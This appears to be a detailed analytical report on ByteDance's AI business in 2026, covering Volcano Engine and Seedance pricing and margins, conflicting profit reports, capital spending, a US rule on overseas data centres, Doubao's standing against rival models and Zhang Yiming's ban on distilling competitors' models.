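The discount need not hurt ByteDance's margin, because the system can reuse most of its earlier work on the contract. How much ByteDance saves depends on how cheaply it can store that work. DeepSeek said its V4.1 Flash model needs a quarter of the fast memory and an eighth of the slower solid-state storage that the previous generation used for this. DeepSeek then cut the price of repeated input.

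ByteDance faces its stiffest price competition on repeated input tokens. After the May cut, DeepSeek charged 0.025 yuan per million of these tokens for V4-Pro, about a fiftieth of the 1.2 yuan that ByteDance charged for Doubao 2.1 Pro in June. The difference is large for an agent that spends most of its time rereading files, so a customer would need to find Doubao clearly better to pay the higher price.

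Idle chips also lower margins, because they lose value whether or not anyone uses them. DeepSeek charges its peak price from 9 a.m. to noon and from 2 to 6 p.m. Beijing time, and half as much at other times, which encourages customers to use machines that would otherwise sit idle. ByteDance has a similar problem with Seedance, which is more than twice as busy on weekdays as on weekends, according to Tan. ByteDance could use the spare capacity for its own apps, but Tan did not say whether it does.

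### Why free models put pressure on a company that sells closed ones

A cloud company that sells access to another developer's model, such as DeepSeek's, has no training costs to recover, so it can profit at any price above its running costs. Clouds selling the same model compete mainly on speed, reliability and price. Tencent could therefore cut the price of DeepSeek's V4 models on its platform by as much as 97.5%.

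Not every model that is free to download threatens ByteDance's prices, because running costs limit how cheaply a model can be offered. Openzeka, a distributor of Nvidia chips, tested Moonshot's very large Kimi K3 model on a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips. The server could read about 4.05 million tokens and write another 4.05 million in an hour. Renting it at $8.99 per chip costs about $72 an hour, or $17.70 for every million tokens read plus a million written. ByteDance charges 36 yuan ($5.30) for the same amount on Doubao 2.1 Pro. A large cloud with its own chips could run K3 for much less than a renter, but CTB with Zhou Zhou reasonably concludes that K3 is unlikely to be a cheap model.

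ByteDance keeps most of its models closed, so no other cloud can undercut it on Doubao or Seedance. But customers can switch from Doubao to DeepSeek for any task DeepSeek handles well enough, and competition among clouds keeps DeepSeek cheap. The price of the best open model therefore limits what ByteDance can charge for similar work. Jiang reports that in June, analysts at Bank of America Securities saw "limited capability gaps" between established Chinese developers. If they are right, that limit applies to much of the text generation that Volcano Engine sells.

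Volcano Engine has responded partly by selling its rivals' models. Its discounted coding and agent plans included DeepSeek V4, Zhipu's GLM-5.1 and MiniMax M3 alongside ByteDance's own. This keeps customers on Volcano Engine, but other clouds can host the same models, and ByteDance can charge only for hosting them, not a premium for having developed a better model.

The pressure could ease if more developers restrict what large clouds may do with their models, as Moonshot did with K3. Xinhua presents Moonshot's licence as part of a move away from releasing models without conditions. But DeepSeek's models affect ByteDance's text prices more, and Tencent was free to sell them at a steep discount.

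### What is known about ByteDance's margins

When asked in June whether revenue was still Volcano Engine's top priority, Tan said the company had always pursued "scale with gross margin", but he gave no margin figure. He also said that Volcano Engine bases its prices on what a token is worth to the customer, not on a target margin. He said customers will switch only if the benefit is at least two to three times the cost of switching. His example was an advertisement that used to cost 100 yuan per second to film and now costs a few yuan with Seedance.

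The most specific margin figure is for Seedance, at 70%. ByteDance spends about 3 yuan on servers and running the model for every 10 yuan of sales, according to 高 and 陈 (2026), in *字节豆包日收入不足百万，Seedance毛利率达70%*. Several people in the AI industry gave 36Kr an estimate of 90%, but Tan said Seedance's profits were not that high and that outsiders were paying too much attention to them. The 70% figure is the better one, though it also rests on unnamed sources.

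Seedance is cheaper to run than its price suggests because of how video models work. A language model generates one token at a time and uses the earlier text for each one, which takes a lot of memory and fast connections between chips. A video model like Seedance can process a large batch of data at once. It still needs a lot of computing power, but the chips exchange less data, so ByteDance can run it on many Chinese-made chips instead of scarce Nvidia ones.

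The 70% margin also depends on how long ByteDance expects to use its chips, because it buys most of them and spreads their cost over those years. If the whole 3 yuan were the cost of chips spread over five years, and the chips became obsolete after three, the cost would rise to 5 yuan and the margin would fall to 50% on the same sales. 高 and 陈 do not report what period ByteDance uses, and the industry has not agreed on the right one.

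The price cuts have largely not affected Seedance so far. Volcano Engine does not discount the standard version, and some of its salespeople persuaded Seedance customers to buy its image model as well. Kuaishou's Kling responded by offering customers discounts of 20% to 30%. But ByteDance introduced Seedance 2.0 Mini at half price, and 高 and 陈 reported the same week that Seedance's revenue growth had slowed.

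If the 70% margin applies to the standard version's price of 46 yuan per million tokens, running that model costs about 14 yuan per million. At the Mini version's price of 23 yuan, the same cost would leave a 40% margin. Mini is presumably a smaller model that costs less to run, but it would have to cost under 7 yuan per million tokens to match the standard version's margin. Even then, ByteDance would need to sell twice as many tokens to earn the same gross profit.

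For text models, the closest comparison is DeepSeek. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that it sets prices to recover the cost of its equipment within ten months. If the equipment lasts 60 months, it brings in six times its cost. Equipment then takes one-sixth of revenue, leaving a gross margin of 83.3% before electricity and other running costs. The Information reported an actual margin of 82.9% for the first seven months of 2026.

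This conflicts with an industry insider's remark in Global Times in June that DeepSeek's prices were approaching the cost of the electricity used to produce the tokens. A company that charged only for electricity would have nothing left to pay for its chips. The remark may be true of repeated input, which takes little computing, but it cannot be true of DeepSeek's sales as a whole. But only two of the seven months in The Information's figure came after the 75% price cut, so DeepSeek's margin may have been lower by the summer.

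DeepSeek's example shows that low prices can go with high margins, but ByteDance's costs can't be inferred from it. DeepSeek sets its prices by adding a profit to its costs. CTB with Zhou Zhou reports that most other Chinese developers first decide how a model should compare with its competitors in quality and price. A company that prices this way may earn a thin margin if its model is expensive to run.

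A rough calculation still gives some idea of ByteDance's overall margin. Suppose Seedance supplies half of Volcano Engine's revenue from model access at a 70% margin, and text and other models supply the rest. The overall margin would be 35% if those other models only covered their running costs, 55% if they earned a 40% margin, and about 76% if they matched DeepSeek's margin. All three figures would be lower if ByteDance counted the cost of free Doubao app use against this revenue.

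In 2025, few customers paid for Seedance, so Volcano Engine's margin depended almost entirely on cheap text models. Seedance 2.0 raised the average margin unless those models' margins were already around 70%. Higher prices for Doubao 2.1 may have raised it further, though a more capable model may also cost more to run.

Tan expects and hopes that language models will become the larger business in the long run. That would make Volcano Engine less dependent on a single video model. But language models face more competition, so the shift could also lower its margin, depending on how quickly text prices fall. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told Global Times that low token prices were likely to become normal and that models would become basic infrastructure, like water or electricity. Tan argues instead that a model that does more valuable work can command a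 higher price. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but his company's June price list is consistent with his claim.

### Selling below cost

China's Price Law prohibits companies from selling below cost to drive out competitors, but it would be difficult to apply to most of the 2026 price cuts. Even DeepSeek, one of the most aggressive sellers, earned far more than its running costs. A regulator would also have to decide whether "cost" includes training. If it does, almost any young AI company could appear to be selling at a loss.

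Two-month discounts of 75% and free chatbots are closer to what the law is meant to prevent. The market regulator warned against excessive competition in February, during the holiday giveaways for such chatbots. Stricter enforcement might protect Volcano Engine from rivals willing to sell text tokens at a loss, but ByteDance would also have to justify its own introductory offers and perhaps the free Doubao app.

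## Does ByteDance make money from AI?

ByteDance makes a large profit overall, but its AI business probably loses money. Selling access to models seems to bring in more than those models cost to run. That surplus has to help pay for a free chatbot with over 200 million daily users, training new models, and equipment that ByteDance is buying well ahead of its sales. Advertising and online shopping cover the loss, which outsiders can only estimate because ByteDance publishes no separate accounts for AI.

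### About 2% of revenue

ByteDance's revenue was about $200 billion in 2025, up 29% from the year before, according to 董's *字节跳动上半年营收直追Meta，但受AI投入拖累，利润降至200亿美元*, which summarizes reporting by The Information. In July, its AI models were earning $4 billion a year, or 2% of that total. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $120 billion, and at that pace the AI share would be 1.7%. iFeng's *TikTok欧洲和拉美营收91亿美元，首次盈利* (2026) cites a lower 2025 revenue figure from Forbes, $186 billion, which barely changes the AI share.

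Douyin is still ByteDance's largest source of revenue, and over 30% comes from abroad, nearly all of it from TikTok. ByteDance's revenue is now about as large as Meta's, which was $117 billion in the first half of the year. AI adds little compared with the growth of these older businesses. ByteDance's first-half revenue was about $28 billion higher than a year earlier. At July's pace, AI models would have brought in only $2 billion over six months, and the actual first-half amount was almost certainly lower.

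### Why profit fell in early 2026

ByteDance's net profit fell by a single-digit percentage to about $20 billion in the first half of 2026, even though revenue rose about 30%. The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending* attributes these figures to three people with knowledge of the results. iFeng's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026) reports that ByteDance did not comment and that its net margin, the share of revenue left after all costs, was about 16.7%, down from 21% in 2024 and 26% in 2023.

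If revenue rose 30% and profit fell by 1–9%, ByteDance earned $20–22 billion on revenue of about $92 billion in the first half of 2025. At the same profit margin, it would have earned $26–29 billion in the first half of 2026. Its costs in that half were therefore roughly $6–9 billion higher than if they had only kept pace with revenue.

The Information attributes the amount mostly to AI, which is plausible, but AI may not explain all of it. A commentary published on 虎嗅 estimates that the value of goods sold through ByteDance's Chinese shopping business grew only about 15% in the first half, after nearly 30% in 2025. ByteDance also sold 80% of TikTok's US data-security business to a joint venture in January, and Chinese media had expected the deal to reduce ByteDance's margin temporarily. The $6–9 billion is an increase from the year before, so it excludes what ByteDance was already spending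 on AI in early 2025.

### Did profit fall 70% in 2025 or rise 27%?

In April 2026, several Chinese outlets reported that ByteDance's net profit had dropped by more than 70% in 2025. In September, The Information put that year's profit at $42 billion, up 27%. Chinese state media have reported both the fall (Li, 2026, *ByteDance's overseas revenue surges, but profits hit by AI spending*, China Daily) and the rise (Zhang, 2026, *ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming’s ascent to Asia’s richest reflects China’s AI monetization*, Global Times).

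Both can be right, because they almost certainly measure profit differently. According to The Standard's *ByteDance profit plunges over 70pc in 2025 on surging AI spending*, Li Liang, a vice president of ByteDance's Douyin Group, responded to the April story in a post. He said the figure followed International Financial Reporting Standards, a widely used set of accounting rules, and reflected both rising investment in new businesses and changes in the cost of preferred stock and share options. Without those cost changes, he said, both revenue and profit grew.

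Preferred stock can change a company's reported profit for reasons that have little to do with how its business is doing. Investors in private companies often hold preferred shares that they can convert or sell back, and international accounting rules often require the company to treat these shares as debt and revalue them every year. If the shares rise from $50 billion in January to $70 billion in December, the company records a cost of $20 billion, although it has paid nobody anything. A company whose value is rising quickly can therefore report a collapse in profit. ByteDance's value seems to have been rising. CapLight, which tracks trading in private companies' shares, put it at $630 billion by September 2026.

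The table compares the figures for 2025. The earliest comes from Bloomberg's *TikTok Owner ByteDance on Track for $50 Billion Profit in 2025* (2025). *ByteDance's Annual Profit Tumbles Over 70% on TikTok Owner's AI Investment* (Lv, 2026) reports the 70% fall, citing one source. Index.vn relays a South China Morning Post estimate that converts that percentage into dollars.

| Date of report | Profit for 2025 | Change from 2024 | Reported by |
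| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | About $50 billion expected | No figure | Bloomberg |
| April 2026 | No amount | Down more than 70% | Lv |
| April 2026 | About $10 billion, estimated | Down 70% | Index.vn |
| September 2026 | $42 billion | Up 27% | 董 |

The $10 billion figure is the least reliable of these. The newspaper calculated it by reducing The Information's 2024 profit figure, about $33 billion, by 70%. But the $33 billion probably leaves out preferred stock and options, because it is also the starting point for the 27% rise in profit to $42 billion. The 70% drop includes those items, so it shouldn't be applied to the $33 billion.

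Bloomberg's number is harder to explain. Its sources said ByteDance earned about $40 billion in the first three quarters. If they used the same measure as The Information, ByteDance would have earned only $2 billion in the fourth quarter, a remarkably sudden drop. They may have counted profit in a third way. Later articles have repeated the confusion. 虎嗅's commentary on the $4 billion, for example, cites the 70% fall but also says ByteDance's 2026 capital spending of over 200 billion yuan equals 60% of its 2025 profit, which is true only if the profit was close to $50 billion.

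The Information's figure is the most useful for judging the AI business. It fits Li Liang's statement and implies a net margin of 21% in 2025, the same as in 2024. Li Liang works for ByteDance and had good reason to play down the fall, but he conceded that the operating margin had slipped in the second half of the year. Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 21)* (2026) quotes him as blaming slower growth in domestic e-commerce and more investment in new businesses. AI spending was therefore probably already reducing ByteDance's profit in late 2025, but by much less than 70%.

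### What ByteDance is spending

ByteDance raised its 2026 budget for data centres, chips and other long-term assets (its capital spending) by at least 25%, according to *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026). If the new total is a little over 200 billion yuan (about $29 billion), the old one was about 160 billion. Part of the increase covers higher memory chip prices, so it won't all buy extra computing power. ByteDance is also giving Chinese-made AI chips a larger share of the budget, partly because the United States could cut off supplies of American ones.

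By early September ByteDance had lined up a syndicated loan, one shared by several banks, of almost the same size. Banks offered so much that it could borrow more than it first planned, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly lines up a $29.6 billion syndicated loan* (2026). The loan is the largest in ByteDance's history, and 董 expects part of it to go into AI infrastructure. ByteDance has to pay for chips when it buys them but will earn the money back over several years. It is borrowing to cover that gap, not because it is in trouble, since it earned $20 billion in six months.

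ByteDance is also on track to pay a competitor, Microsoft, more than $1 billion a year for AI, mostly for OpenAI's models, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *ByteDance is Microsoft's biggest AI customer* (Constantin, 2026). That is about a quarter of what ByteDance's own models were earning in July. OpenAI does not sell directly to companies in China, but Microsoft sets its own policy there and offers OpenAI's models through its cloud. Constantin does not explain what ByteDance uses the models for. ByteDance's AI apps for users abroad once ran on other companies' models, so they may account for some of the bill.

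ByteDance could eventually save money with its own chip. The Information reported in May that it was developing one for inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. A chip that only does inference can be simpler than Nvidia's general-purpose ones, and ByteDance would not have to pay another company's profit on each chip. Designing a chip is expensive, but ByteDance could spread the cost over the 180 trillion tokens it handles a day. 董 gives no budget or completion date, and adds that ByteDance is still looking for ways to buy existing advanced chips.

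These outlays affect profit at different times.

| Outlay | Amount | When it reduces profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capital spending in 2026 | Over 200 billion yuan (about $29 billion) | Over the years that the equipment lasts |
| Bank loan | $29.6 billion | Only through interest |
| Payments to Microsoft | Over $1 billion a year | At once |
| Its own inference chip | No figure | Much of the research at once, the chips over several years |

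### Why the spending is not the loss

ByteDance's AI models bring in 27.2 billion yuan a year, and its capital spending for 2026 is 200 billion yuan. Companies spread the price of equipment over the years they use it (depreciation), so if everything ByteDance buys in 2026 lasts five years, the cost is 40 billion yuan a year. In 2026 itself it would be only about 20 billion, because ByteDance will have owned the average machine for half the year. Subtracting the full 200 billion from one year's sales would overstate ByteDance's AI costs for that year and give a loss of over 170 billion yuan.

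ByteDance uses some of the equipment to run the free Doubao app and train new models rather than to serve paying AI customers. It may also use some to select videos and advertisements for Douyin and TikTok, and any extra money this brings in counts as advertising revenue. ByteDance has not said how it divides the budget among these uses.

But depreciation only delays the cost. If ByteDance spent 200 billion yuan every year for five years, the yearly charge would climb to 200 billion. If the equipment bought in 2026 lasted only three years, it would cost about 67 billion yuan a year instead of 40 billion.

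The budget makes sense only if ByteDance expects to use far more AI than it does now. If it used all of the 2026 equipment to sell models at a gross margin of 55%, a mid-range guess for Volcano Engine's model sales, direct costs would be 45% of revenue. Even if the 40 billion yuan of depreciation were the only direct cost, with nothing for electricity, ByteDance would need sales of about 89 billion yuan a year, more than three times July's pace. Seedance's growth in 2026 shows that such an increase is possible, but one product's first few months are a weak basis for a five-year forecast.

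### What the free Doubao app costs

虎嗅 reports that LatePost put the Doubao app's computing cost at tens of millions of yuan a day and its revenue at less than 1 million. Both figures are for the first half of 2026, so the revenue includes almost nothing from subscriptions.

"Tens of millions" covers a wide range. At 20 million yuan a day, the app would cost 7.3 billion yuan a year ($1.1 billion), and at 90 million it would cost 33 billion ($4.8 billion). With 200 million daily users, that is between 0.10 and 0.45 yuan per person per day. An ordinary user brings in less than that, about 0.005 yuan.

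Subscriptions would have to grow a lot to close the gap. ByteDance would need about 10.6 million subscribers on the cheapest yearly plan, at 688 yuan, to cover 7.3 billion yuan. That is 2.8% of the app's monthly users in June. Covering 33 billion yuan would take 48 million subscribers, or 12.5%. Morgan Stanley's most optimistic assumption was that 3% of users would pay, which would be just enough to cover the lower amount. ByteDance would need more subscribers than these figures suggest, because subscribers cost more to serve than free users.

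In May, the Chinese brokerage Guolian Minsheng Securities estimated ByteDance's total daily cost, including the free Doubao service, at 132 to 240 million yuan. That is 48 to 88 billion yuan a year ($7–13 billion). Using the upper end, 虎嗅 writes that the yearly loss would approach 100 billion yuan, but this treats the whole cost as a loss. Subtracting the 27.2 billion yuan a year that the models earn at July's pace leaves a loss of 21 to 60 billion yuan ($3–9 billion).

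Even that range is uncertain, because the costs come from a May report and the revenue from July. 虎嗅 also doesn't explain how the brokerage reached its figures, including whether they cover training new models or how many years the brokerage assumed the chips would last. Either choice could change the total by tens of billions of yuan a year.

Dividing the brokerage's estimate of 132 to 240 million yuan a day by April's 120 trillion daily tokens gives an average of 1.1 to 2 yuan per million tokens. ByteDance was selling a small Doubao model for 0.15 yuan per million input tokens in 2025, so simple chat surely costs much less than that average to run. Video generation and expensive new models would raise the average, but the estimate still looks high unless the brokerage included training or other costs, which it may well have done.

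It is more useful to compare the free app's cost with the models' gross profit. At July's pace, the models brought in about 75 million yuan a day in revenue. Gross margins of 35% to 76% would leave 26 to 57 million yuan a day after running costs. That would pay for the free app if LatePost's "tens of millions" means 20 million, but not if it means 60 million or more. ByteDance also has to pay for training, research salaries and sales staff. To break even, the AI business as a whole would need a high margin, a free app that costs little to run and very little spending on developing its next models, and ByteDance plainly does not meet the last condition.

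### The US rule on overseas data centres

American export controls have long kept Nvidia's best chips out of China, but Chinese companies could still rent them abroad and train models on them over the internet. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that ByteDance and Alibaba were doing this in Southeast Asia, according to *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상* (황, 2026).

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 largely closes this route. The US Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), wants to stop companies from using remote computing to get around the limits on shipping chips (BIS, 2026). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a US licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing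 power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China. This includes ByteDance's foreign subsidiaries, because ByteDance has its headquarters in Beijing.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. It takes about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 model, to reach that threshold, or fewer of its newer chips. A company could run a modest AI service on that many, but developers train leading models on tens of thousands. The rule adds together the computing power of linked sites, so a company can't get around the threshold by splitting the work among them.

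Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Those that carry on without one may "face future export restrictions", so an operator that hopes to buy more American chips would take a large risk by keeping ByteDance as a customer. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It exempts many American companies from this requirement, but the limit on serving Chinese customers applies worldwide, so ByteDance could not avoid it by renting from an American firm in Malaysia.

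ByteDance seems to have a lot at stake. 황 reports that DayOne, a Singapore-based data-centre company, got 69% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from a single customer, which Reuters presumed to be ByteDance. In October DayOne raised another $3.67 billion to expand in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Developers often borrow against long leases with customers like this. If ByteDance has signed such leases, it may have to keep paying for buildings it can no longer fill with new chips, unless its contracts let it leave.

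Some of ByteDance's overseas computing may be exempt from the rule, which has an exception for commercial recommender systems. The exception could cover the software that picks the next video on TikTok, but it would not obviously cover training a language model or making videos with Seedance. It is also unclear whether the rule covers the OpenAI models that ByteDance uses through Microsoft, since buying answers from a model is different from renting the chips that run it.

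Nvidia responded within days by telling its partners in Southeast Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* on 1 December. Chinese cloud companies and AI developers had expected the rule and tried to secure Nvidia computing abroad beforehand, but the article does not report how much ByteDance obtained.

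ByteDance's costs will probably rise, though neither the company nor any of these reports gives an estimate. It may have to pay more for the little overseas computing still open to it, or move work to China and use chips that are slower or harder to program. Its current AI revenue is fairly safe, because most of it seems to come from customers in China and Seedance can run on Chinese-made chips. Training large language models is more exposed because it depends much more on fast connections between powerful chips. Sales to customers abroad are also more exposed, because those customers would otherwise get quicker service from a data centre nearby.

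The rule could even complicate ByteDance's effort to make its own chip. It gives factories fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from a designer without US approval is not meant for AI data centres, and the options depend partly on where the designer's parent company is based. ByteDance's chip is meant for AI data centres, so a factory outside China that uses American technology would probably need a US licence to make it.

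## Are ByteDance's own models strong enough to keep business customers?

ByteDance's video models probably are strong enough, since studios have paid nearly twice the price of comparable Chinese models to use Seedance. Its language models are less attractive. By August 2026 Kimi and Qwen ranked well above Doubao, and ByteDance's chief executive admitted that the best foreign models had pulled further ahead. The company plans a much larger model to catch up. Meanwhile, it lets customers of Doubao Work, its office agent, use rivals' models within the product.

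### How quickly a customer can leave

Leaving Feishu is much harder than switching text models. A company that buys access to a text model by the token can often switch sellers within days. Its programmers connect their software to the new model, test it on their usual tasks and rewrite any instructions it handles badly.

A low price only partly protects a weaker model from competition, especially in coding and office work. Suppose one model costs 1 yuan per attempt at a programming task and succeeds half the time, while a better one costs 1.60 yuan and succeeds nine times in ten. A finished task costs 2 yuan on average with the cheaper model and 1.78 yuan with the better one, which also leaves the programmer fewer failures to find and fix.

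ByteDance was late to coding. 陈 and 高 (2026), in *字节讨论训超5万亿参数模型，张一鸣：不蒸馏、别被Coding这种短期热点影响*, a LatePost report, describe how Anthropic won over programmers and businesses early in the year while China's large companies were fighting for consumers. Zhipu's GLM-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 were clearly better at coding than ByteDance's model at the time.

陈 and 高 write that this lag has hurt ByteDance's revenue. The Doubao models handled 180 trillion tokens a day in June, short of the 250 to 300 trillion ByteDance had planned. But they attribute the slower token growth to Seedance. People close to Volcano Engine told them that Seedance and the image model Seedream accounted for more than half of all Doubao tokens.

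That share is almost certainly wrong as a count of tokens. At Seedance's standard price of 46 yuan per million, even a tenth of 180 trillion tokens would cost over 800 million yuan a day, about 11 times the daily revenue of all ByteDance's models in July. The sources may have meant the share of spending. If Seedance brought in half of the $4 billion, it used only about 1 trillion tokens a day, so nearly all of the missing 70 to 120 trillion must have been for other uses, mostly text. This makes the shortfall stronger evidence of weak demand for the language models than 陈 and 高 suggest, although some of it may be free use of the Doubao app.

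### Where the Doubao language models stand

ByteDance released Doubao 2.0 in mid-February and compared its Pro model with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, according to TechNode (2026). The market paid more attention to Zhipu's GLM-5, which came out at almost the same time. Version 2.1 of Doubao followed on 23 June, and ByteDance upgraded its Pro model in September. 钛媒体's *豆包死磕“10万亿* reports that version 2.2, planned for August, had still not come out by 7 December. While customers waited, Moonshot released Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, Zhipu reached GLM-5.4, and MiniMax released M4.

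ByteDance's own results for version 2.1 look strong. ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.1 Officially Released* (2026) lists the highest score on GDPVal, a test of how well models complete real work tasks, and a top-tier result on Agents' Last Exam, a new test of difficult professional work. But ByteDance chose the tests and competitors, and it designed several of the tests itself. It also acknowledges that the model can improve on the hardest open-ended tasks.

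Few outside results exist for ByteDance's models. The table combines a coding leaderboard that ByteDance Seed cites, a general ranking from 钛媒体's *张一鸣的10万亿参数大模型* (2026), and scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that Willison (2026) reports.

| Test | Doubao | Other models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code Arena, web page design and coding (June) | 8th, with 1,539 points (preview of 2.1) | No figure |
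| General ranking, name not given (August) | 21st (2.1 Pro) | Kimi K3 2nd, Qwen 3.8 Max 4th |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (August) | No figure | GLM-5.2 53, DeepSeek V4 Pro 53, Qwen 3.8 27B 52, GPT-5.6 Luna 52 |

Doubao is probably better than its 21st place suggests. Rankings like this often list several versions of one company's model, so fewer than 20 companies may have had a better one. The ranking also predates the September upgrade. On SaaS-Bench's business tasks, Doubao did as well as GPT-5.5, but all the models completed so few tasks that the test hardly shows which is better.

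In the Artificial Analysis scores, Qwen 3.8 27B came within a point of a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The Qwen model has only 27 billion, which makes it much cheaper to run, so ByteDance has to compete with cheap models as well as with the best ones.

ByteDance's managers have openly acknowledged that its models lag behind. Liang Rubo, the chief executive, told staff on 6 August that the gap with leading foreign language models had widened, 虎嗅 reports. He also admitted that Doubao was not outstanding at coding, according to 智东西's *曝字节训10亿参数大模型，或超Mythos 5，张一鸣、梁汝波先后发声* (2026). 钛媒体's *字节公开AGI自研路线* (2026) quotes Zhu Wenjia, who leads the later stages of training at Seed, as saying in December that the company was "not running at the front". These admissions are stronger evidence than a single ranking because the company had good reason to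 avoid making them.

The gap with Kimi and GLM probably matters more for keeping customers in China than the gap with American models, which are more expensive and harder to buy there.

### Seedance

陈 and 高 write that people quickly recognised Seedance 2.0 as the world's strongest video model after its release in February. They give no test scores, but studios were willing to queue and pay a high price for it, which supports the claim, at least for the first half of the year.

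ByteDance got there by doing more pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of material. In 2025 most developers of video models thought this would bring little improvement, so they moved their effort to post-training, which refines what the model has learned. Kuaishou tried a larger version of its Kling model but gave up partway. ByteDance spent nearly a year on a model with 200 billion parameters. Zeng Yan, who was born in 1997 and joined the company straight from university, had argued for at least that size.

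One ByteDance employee told 陈 and 高 that Seedance proved users naturally move to the most capable product, so the company need not worry too much about being behind for a while. That is encouraging for a company with a better language model on the way, but it also means Seedance's customers could leave just as quickly if a rival made a better video model.

### Why ByteDance refuses to distil

ByteDance could improve its language models faster by distilling a rival's. A developer does this by sending the rival's model many questions, collecting the answers and, where possible, the reasoning behind them, and training its own model to produce similar text. This saves time and computing power because the rival's model has already worked through the problems. Developers also distil their own large models into smaller ones, which is uncontroversial.

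In late July, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told Seed's staff that the company would not distill rivals' models, even if it fell behind for a time. Two employees told The Information about this, and *张一鸣：字节seed不会依赖AI蒸馏技术改进模型* (罗, 2026) reports that people inside ByteDance confirmed it. Zhang argued that distillation copies what Claude can already do, so companies that rely on it can get closer to Anthropic but will struggle to move ahead.

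董 describes the ban as covering leading American models. 虎嗅 reports that after the meeting Seed also barred its staff from distilling open-weight models, such as Kimi K3, and began checking its records for signs that anyone had done so.

ByteDance has not always kept to this principle. In December 2023 The Verge reported that ByteDance had secretly used OpenAI's technology to develop a language model, and OpenAI suspended its account. ByteDance replied that it had used GPT-generated text to annotate data early in the project, and had removed that text from its training data around mid-2023.

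Seed's staff have since debated distillation at least three times, according to 虎嗅, which warns that this history comes from a single outlet. The first debate followed DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. Another came late that year, when American labs were installing Nvidia chips that Chinese labs could not buy, and another followed the release of Kimi K3 in July 2026. That month, some staff proposed distilling only open-weight models, which ByteDance could run on its own machines without breaking a rival's terms of service. 钛媒体 writes that Zhang vetoed the idea every time, but 虎嗅 only infers that he stopped it in 2025.

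Zhu gave the technical reasons at an event on 3 December, as 邓 and 张 (2026) reported in *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线*. He expects models to do more of their reasoning in internal calculations that people cannot read, which would leave less for a rival to copy. He also said that distilled data hides which of a team's methods work better, which is what the team most needs to know. Suppose Seed pre-trains two models on text selected in different ways, and one way is much better. If it then trains both on a few trillion tokens of Claude's answers, both may do well on tests, and the team will not learn which selection method to use next time.

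### Was it really about TikTok?

*ByteDance founder shuns AI distillation, wary of more US scrutiny* (Hess, 2026) links the decision to fear of the American government. The timing fits that explanation. In February, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fake accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 model into Kimi K3. As TikTok's owner, ByteDance has more to lose from such an accusation than its Chinese rivals do.

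Liang called this explanation guesswork. He said ByteDance wanted the team to delay gratification and build strong technical foundations, which would matter for reaching artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). 虎嗅 sees some support for his account in the ban's breadth, because distilling an open-weight model like K3 would break no rules and pose no risk to TikTok.

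If ByteDance had trained on K3 a few days after the White House called K3 a copy of an American model, it would have risked being accused of copying that model indirectly. A complete ban is also easier to explain to a regulator than one with exceptions. The technical reasons alone justify the ban, but caution about TikTok probably made the decision easier.

### The critics' case

钛媒体's August commentary accepts the technical argument but asks whether the ban is strategic patience or an excuse for failing to catch up, and whether the founder's technical purism leaves ByteDance too little room for error. DoNews reports that some ByteDance employees see the ban as one reason the company's language models trail those of other Chinese labs.

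The strength of this criticism depends on how much distillation helped the rivals, which nobody outside those companies knows. Alibaba says it does not train on the output of proprietary models, and DeepSeek has denied that R1 learned from OpenAI's reasoning examples. The charge against Kimi K3 looks doubtful too, because Fable 5 became publicly available only 15 days before K3 came out. If distillation contributed little to K3, lifting the ban would help ByteDance less than the critics think. ByteDance would then have the more awkward task of explaining how a company with fewer people, less money and fewer chips built a much better language model.

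Zhu conceded that ByteDance could end up in a very weak position, or suffer serious harm, if its own research falls behind. Zhang reportedly told staff in November that data was still a major problem for Seed and that ByteDance might not catch up with the world's best until 2029 or 2030. Doubao Work's first yearly contracts come up for renewal in August 2027, so ByteDance must persuade customers to stay well before 2029.

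Critics say less about ByteDance's other unusual choice, keeping most of its models closed. 董 reports that it is the only major Chinese developer to do this, and that businesses use its models mainly through its own cloud. Exceptions include Seed-OSS, a language model it released in 2025. Keeping models closed stops other clouds from selling them for less, but a bank that wants to run a model on its own machines has to look elsewhere. A company that builds on an open model such as GLM can also change cloud providers without changing models. An open model is therefore safer for a cautious buyer, unless the closed one is clearly better.

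### Seed's new structure

ByteDance reorganised Seed's foundation-model team in mid-August. The team had previously worked in groups for text, code, images and so on, each with its own data and post-training staff. TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) names four new departments:

| Department | Work |
| --- | --- |
| Pretrain Data | Data for pre-training |
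| Horizon RL | Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and getting scores |
| Product Posttrain-Work | Agents and business uses, for products including Doubao and Dola |
| Product Posttrain-Chat | Chat models for consumers |

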